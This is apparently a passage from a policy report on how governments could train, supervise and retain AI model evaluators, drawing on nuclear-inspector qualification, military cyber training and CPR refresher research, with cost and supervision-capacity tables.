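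A programme can have a good placement rate without adding to the number of evaluators, because its graduates might have found the jobs anyway or the employers might have hired other people who were equally good. This matters because there may be no shortage of junior applicants. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety research programmes in 2026, and Żurek's view that senior mentors and experienced managers are in shorter supply.

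Governments then have to keep the people they hire. Companies pay more than AISI, and staff have been leaving its American counterpart. Neither institute seems to publish how many evaluators leave each year or how many go to AI companies. An evaluator who moves to a company may still do useful safety work, but the government can no longer assign them to a test.

### The cost of 200 evaluators

Suppose a government wants 200 working evaluators, about twice AISI's technical staff in March 2026. The number it gets is:

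working evaluators after a year = starters × share finishing × share passing a test × share placed × share still in post

"Placed" here means hired by the government to do evaluations, and "still in post" means a year after starting that job. The table gives a pessimistic (low) and an optimistic (high) case for each format:

| | Bootcamp, low | Bootcamp, high | Part-time, low | Part-time, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
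| Finishing | 85% | 95% | 55% | 90% |
| Passing a test | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Placed | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Still in post | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| **Starters needed** | **2,092** | **488** | **3,233** | **515** |
| Programme cost | £25.1m | £5.9m | £8.1m | £1.3m |
| Trainees' wages | £10.5m | £2.4m | £16.2m | £2.6m |
| **Total (rounded)** | **£35.6m** | **£8.3m** | **£24.2m** | **£3.9m** |

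In the high bootcamp case, 488 people start, about 464 finish, 371 pass, 223 get a job and 200 are still there a year later.

All the percentages are assumptions, some with more behind them than others:

- **Finishing:** the high figures are close to ARENA's and TARA's results. The low part-time figure falls between AIS Collab Germany's two rates, and the low bootcamp figure is a guess.
- **Passing:** these are guesses, and they are the same for both formats because no evidence shows which one teaches evaluation better.
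- **Placed:** the high figure is about the MATS rate. The low one is half that, since many graduates would join companies or fail to get a clearance.
- **Still in post:** these are guesses.
- **Cost:** both courses have 25 days of training on full pay. A bootcamp place costs £12,000, near the middle of the ARENA estimates. A part-time place costs £2,500, which is TARA's cost scaled up to 25 days plus an allowance for paid organisers and rooms. Dropouts cost as much as finishers.

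The part-time programme is cheaper in both cases, but including wages narrows the gap. In the high case, the bootcamp costs about 4.5 times as much without wages and about twice as much with them. Most of the remaining difference comes from ARENA's costs. If a bootcamp could run at ML4Good's daily cost, a place would cost roughly £3,600, and the two formats would cost nearly the same per working evaluator.

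The comparison also assumes that both formats teach equally well. In the low case, the part-time programme stays cheaper as long as its finishers pass at least about two-thirds as often as the bootcamp's. In the high case, they need to pass only about half as often.

Expanding a bootcamp would probably push it towards the low case. A group of 488 starters would fill about 18 ARENA courses, and recruiting that many while offering places to only 6% of applicants would take about 8,000 applications. A less selective bootcamp would probably have more dropouts and a lower pass rate.

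Getting graduates into jobs matters more than stopping dropouts. In the low part-time case, raising completion from 55% to 90% would cut the number of starters needed from 3,233 to 1,976, while doubling the share of graduates placed in jobs would cut it to 1,617. If the government trained serving officials for specific posts and 95% of those who passed took them up, it would need 1,021 starters. Those officials would have to know enough programming and statistics to pass, and their old departments would have to replace them.

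Keeping evaluators can also be cheaper than training new ones. If a quarter of the 200 leave each year, the government has to replace 50 people, compared with 20 if a tenth leave. If a pay rise of £20,000 each made that difference, it would cost £4 million a year and avoid 30 replacements. In the low bootcamp case, a replacement costs about £178,000, so the pay rise would save £5.3 million in training, more than it cost. In the high case, a replacement costs about £41,000, so the pay rise would save only £1.2 million, and the government would have to justify the remaining £2.8 million by the value of keeping experienced staff.

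## Supervised work and refresher training in other professions

A government that hires a graduate has to decide when that person can run an evaluation alone. Nuclear regulators and military cyber units face the same kind of decision, and they require recruits to take a course, work under supervision and pass an assessment, then return for refresher training. AI institutes could copy most of this sequence, but supervision takes up the time of experienced staff, and the institutes have few of them.

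### How nuclear inspectors qualify

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. The IAEA says recruits train for months before their first inspections. Vidaurre-Henry, Lichliter and Killeen (2001), who worked at the agency, described an introductory course on nuclear material accounting, surveillance and measuring equipment, followed by a full inspection exercise. The IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010) followed 13 recruits who took written and oral tests and finished with an exercise at an operating nuclear power plant. Their trainers accepted that they couldn't teach everything and aimed to prepare recruits to start work in the field.

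The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives new inspectors 24 months to qualify. Basic training earns them a certificate to do limited inspection work under close supervision, but the Commission doesn't yet expect them to reach conclusions on their own. They then learn general inspection skills and a speciality, such as fire protection or cybersecurity. Most written exams have a pass mark of 70%.

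A board of at least three people then questions each candidate for about two hours. The candidate's own supervisor can't chair it. The NRC tells boards to focus on realistic situations and not to spend long testing recall of technical facts. The board can recommend full qualification, more training followed by another attempt, or no further attempt.

Resident inspectors, who work at a particular power plant, can take a different route with few compulsory courses. The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) divides it into three stages:

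| Stage | Usual length | Work the trainee does | Who decides they are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | A few weeks | Visits a plant safely; learns to recognise and report an allegation | A mentor, task by task |
| Basic | Several months | Learns basic inspection duties under direct supervision | The trainee's branch chief, after watching them work at a plant |
| Apprentice | Not fixed | Does the daily work alone and learns the harder parts from a senior inspector | A panel of at least three, using two to three hours of scenarios |

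Trainees ask for an assessment when they think they can do a task alone. A mentor watches and records either "met standards" or "not ready yet", with reasons. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) also tells managers to provide enough mentors and give them time away from their normal inspections. For the final assessment, candidates get the scenarios 30 to 45 days in advance, and panel members score them separately before discussing the result.

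The NRC's *Maintaining Qualifications* (2025) requires qualified inspectors to take a short refresher every year and a longer one roughly every three years. Managers choose the topics for the annual refresher partly from weaknesses in recent inspections. Inspectors of reactor operations must complete at least 72 hours of technical training in each three-year cycle, or about three working days a year, and half of that training is linked to a simulator course. Inspectors who let their qualification lapse after changing jobs can still join a team under its leader's supervision, but they can't inspect alone until they have caught up.

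These rules don't always work in practice. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) checked records for 148 staff in jobs that required a qualification. The central systems held records for 85 of them, and managers supplied another 15. A further 41 people were still training, and nobody could find records for the other seven. In a staff survey with a 26% response rate, 67% said they relied on themselves to remember refreshers, 25% said they got no reminder, and 11% said they got an automatic email (people could choose more than one answer). The audit covered records and reminders, so it doesn't show whether anyone had lost skill. But an AI institute could avoid the same problem with one shared list of who can do which tasks alone and when each approval expires.

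### Where cyber-defence training stalled

In 2013, US Cyber Command began building 133 teams, with a planned total of nearly 6,200 people, to defend military networks and carry out cyber operations. It announced in May 2018 that all the teams were fully operational. By that November, many no longer had enough trained people, according to *DOD Training* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

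According to the auditors, the problem arose largely because Cyber Command and the armed services had focused more on getting every team to the "fully operational" milestone by a deadline than on keeping teams ready afterwards. The services also moved trained people between teams, which weakened the teams they left. Security clearances took a long time, and busy teams had little time to train. An AI institute that counts how many people have ever qualified could also neglect to keep them ready.

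To keep skills current, the command required each team to recertify every two years, or sooner if half its members had changed. However, the services supplied their own assessors for about half of the certifications, and some assessors came from the same chain of command as the team. Army and Air Force officials also told the GAO that the checklists didn't make clear how well a team had to do each task.

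National Guard members and reservists serve part-time, generally training one weekend a month and two weeks a year, and even a few extra days of courses meant negotiating time off from their main jobs. Cyber Command and the Army sent mobile training teams to them to reduce travel. LawAI's proposed reserve corps of AI experts would probably face the same scheduling problem.

The Defense Department has since acted on all eight of the GAO's recommendations, but training is still slow. In December 2022, the GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* reported that some people started their assigned work 18 months or more after arriving at Cyber Command. For one specialist role, training and certification took from one to nearly three years and cost an estimated $220,000 to $500,000 per person. The Navy and Air Force require people who train for that role to serve three years in return. A similar condition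 might help an AI institute keep its evaluators, though it could put off applicants with better-paid offers.

### Refreshers for a skill people rarely use

Resuscitation is a good subject for studying refreshers because many people who learn it seldom use it, and a training manikin can score every attempt. In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 475 American nursing students to four practice sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Each session began with a test without feedback, in which students gave 60 chest compressions and 12 breaths with a bag and mask. They then watched short videos and practised with feedback on a screen. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 75.

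All the students already had a certificate in basic life support, but the groups' average scores on the first test were only 55 to 62 for compressions and 16 to 23 for breaths.

The second test gives an unusually clear measure of forgetting. By then every group had done one session, and the main difference between them was how long they had waited:

| Time since the first session | Compressions | Breaths |
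|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80.6 | 70.1 |
| 7 days | 80.3 | 62.3 |
| 30 days | 77.1 | 53.3 |
| 90 days | 68.5 | 43.6 |

For breaths, the students who waited a day scored 52 points higher than on their first test, while those who waited 90 days scored 21 points higher. About 60% of the gain had therefore disappeared within three months. That is faster than average skill decay, perhaps because the students had practised only once in the trial. The figures leave out the 79 students who didn't complete all four sessions.

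The trial doesn't show which schedule preserves the skill best. At the start of the fourth session, the daily group averaged 88 for breaths and the quarterly group 68, but the daily group had practised the day before and the quarterly group three months before. The quarterly group's average for breaths still rose over the four tests, from 23 to 44, 61 and then 68. The gains from the refreshers accumulated despite the long gaps, although three sessions weren't enough to bring the average up to the pass mark.

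Evidence on longer intervals is mixed. Oermann and colleagues cite a trial by Anderson and colleagues in which nurses who practised monthly did better than those who practised every three, six or 12 months. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills according to training frequency* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between three-month and six-month intervals, with average scores of 96% and 95%. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* cites a study of 205 medical students who retained 90% after one month and 62% after 30 months. Because these figures are averages, many of the people tested could still have failed.

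Lee (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* and concluded that spaced training generally preserved skills better than a single session. Many of the studies had a moderate risk of bias. Lee also wrongly describes the trial by Oermann and colleagues as a comparison of spaced and massed practice with a three-month follow-up, so the individual trials are a better guide.

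In *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of training in children's resuscitation, as little as two minutes of refresher practice a month seemed able to improve performance and preserve skills for longer. However, frequent sessions can lead to high dropout and extra cost, according to the same review.

For evaluators, the closest equivalent to resuscitation practice is an emergency shutdown drill, and they could reasonably start with five minutes a month on a test system. Resuscitation follows the same steps each time and trainees get an immediate score, so these trials can't show how often evaluators should practise judging transcripts. They could judge a new case every month or two, but that interval is a guess based on the research on spacing.

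### What has evidence behind it

Refreshers have the strongest evidence of any stage in this sequence, though most of it comes from simple, repetitive skills. The other stages are based largely on custom. The NRC uses its boards' results and inspectors' feedback to improve its training, but these can't show whether inspectors would be worse after 12 months of training than after 24, or whether a three-year refresher cycle is better than a two-year one. Neither the IAEA's accounts nor the GAO's audits compare supervised trainees with people who started work straight after a course.

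There are still good indirect reasons for supervised work. It gives trainees specific feedback on whole, realistic tasks, and it starts soon after the course, before they have forgotten much. It also limits the damage a beginner can do. If a new evaluator can propose network permissions but a senior colleague has to approve them, the institute gets that protection whether or not the trainee learns faster.

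### Stable rules and changing models

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant with written requirements, using procedures that change fairly slowly. AI evaluators often have to design the test as well as run it, and a new model can make last year's precautions inadequate. The NRC's three-year refresher cycle would be far too slow for them. If AISI had adopted it when it opened in November 2023, its first staff might not have been due for a full refresher until after the incident of summer 2026.

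The NRC has a better rule for AI institutes to copy. When it changes an inspection procedure, it decides whether inspectors need new training. If they do, those who will use the procedure have to complete the training. Similarly, when a new model is much better at hacking, an AI institute could suspend approvals for cyber tests until evaluators have reviewed the containment rules and passed a new case.

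Supervisors can also pass on bad habits. Before the incident, an experienced evaluator could have taught a recruit that open internet access was normal in cyber tests. A mentor in the nuclear industry can compare a trainee's work with a written standard, but AI evaluation has fewer settled standards. Recruits therefore need to study recent incidents and seeded cases as well as work with a mentor, and someone from outside the team should help assess the recruits.

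AI evaluation suits this kind of training well in one respect, because automated evaluations are short enough for a recruit to take part in eight or more in six months. The recruit could start by checking transcripts, then design a few tasks, and later run a whole evaluation while a senior colleague watched. That would give them several rounds of feedback on the same kinds of decision.

### How many recruits an institute can supervise

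Suppose a small institute has 30 technical staff, including six who are experienced enough to supervise and have time to do it. If each supervises two or three recruits, the institute can train 12 to 18 at once. The number it can train in a year depends on how long they need supervision:

recruits a year = supervisors × recruits per supervisor × 12 ÷ months of supervision

| Months of supervision | Two recruits each | Three recruits each |
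|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 a year | 36 a year |
| 12 | 12 a year | 18 a year |
| 24 | 6 a year | 9 a year |

If a fifth of the 30 staff left every year, the institute would need six recruits a year to replace them. If each recruit needed 24 months of supervision and each supervisor took two recruits, the institute would never grow.

Supervision also reduces how much testing an institute can do. If each recruit takes half a day of a supervisor's working week, two recruits take 20% of it and three take 30%. The six supervisors are probably also the people the institute most needs for its hardest evaluations.

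This limit makes the goal of 200 working evaluators look much harder. A government would have to hire between 223 and 267 people to allow for those who leave within a year. If it hired them all at once and supervised them for 12 months, it would need between 75 and 134 supervisors. The size of AISI's whole technical staff in March 2026 fell within that range. Spreading the hiring evenly over three years would cut the number of supervisors needed to between 25 and 45, before allowing for further departures. More course places wouldn't speed this up unless the courses reduced the supervision graduates needed.

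Bootcamps and part-time programmes could therefore also be compared by how long their graduates need supervision. If graduates of one format needed nine months and graduates of the other needed 12, the same supervisors could train a third more people a year from the first format. In the example where each supervisor has three recruits, that means 24 a year instead of 18. Institutes could measure this by recording how long each recruit takes to earn approval for each task, as long as the assessors don't know which course the recruit took.

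### Borrowing supervisors

Mentored programmes such as MATS and SPAR let people do some of their supervised work before a government hires them. A fellow who has spent three months on an evaluation project should need less help than someone who has only taken a course. But most fellows do research rather than a fixed set of evaluation tasks, so an employer can't easily tell what they can do alone.

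Mentors could record which tasks they watched and whether the fellow was ready to do them independently, as NRC mentors do. The NRC lets managers accept earlier experience in place of some requirements if they document the reasons. Cyber Command has a similar policy and exempted about 85% of roughly 700 applicants from at least one course. The GAO found that the command hadn't written the task lists needed to judge these requests consistently. For AI evaluators, a short performance test would be safer than relying on a list of previous jobs.

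Secondments, in which people work temporarily for another organisation, could help smaller institutes. The IAEA has run a traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals since 1983. It lasts ten months and gives priority to people from countries with little or no nuclear industry. A large AI institute could similarly host evaluators from smaller ones. This would take up its supervisors' time at first, but the visitors could supervise others when they returned home. Experienced staff on loan from AI companies could supervise as soon as they started, though clearances could delay them and they shouldn't assess their own employer's models.

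Joint tests like the July 2025 exercise let institutes learn from each other's specialists without moving people. Institutes could get more training out of these exercises by having recruits in different countries judge the same 30 transcripts separately, then discuss their disagreements with a senior evaluator on a video call. This would let one supervisor give feedback to a dozen recruits, although someone nearby would still have to watch each recruit run a test.
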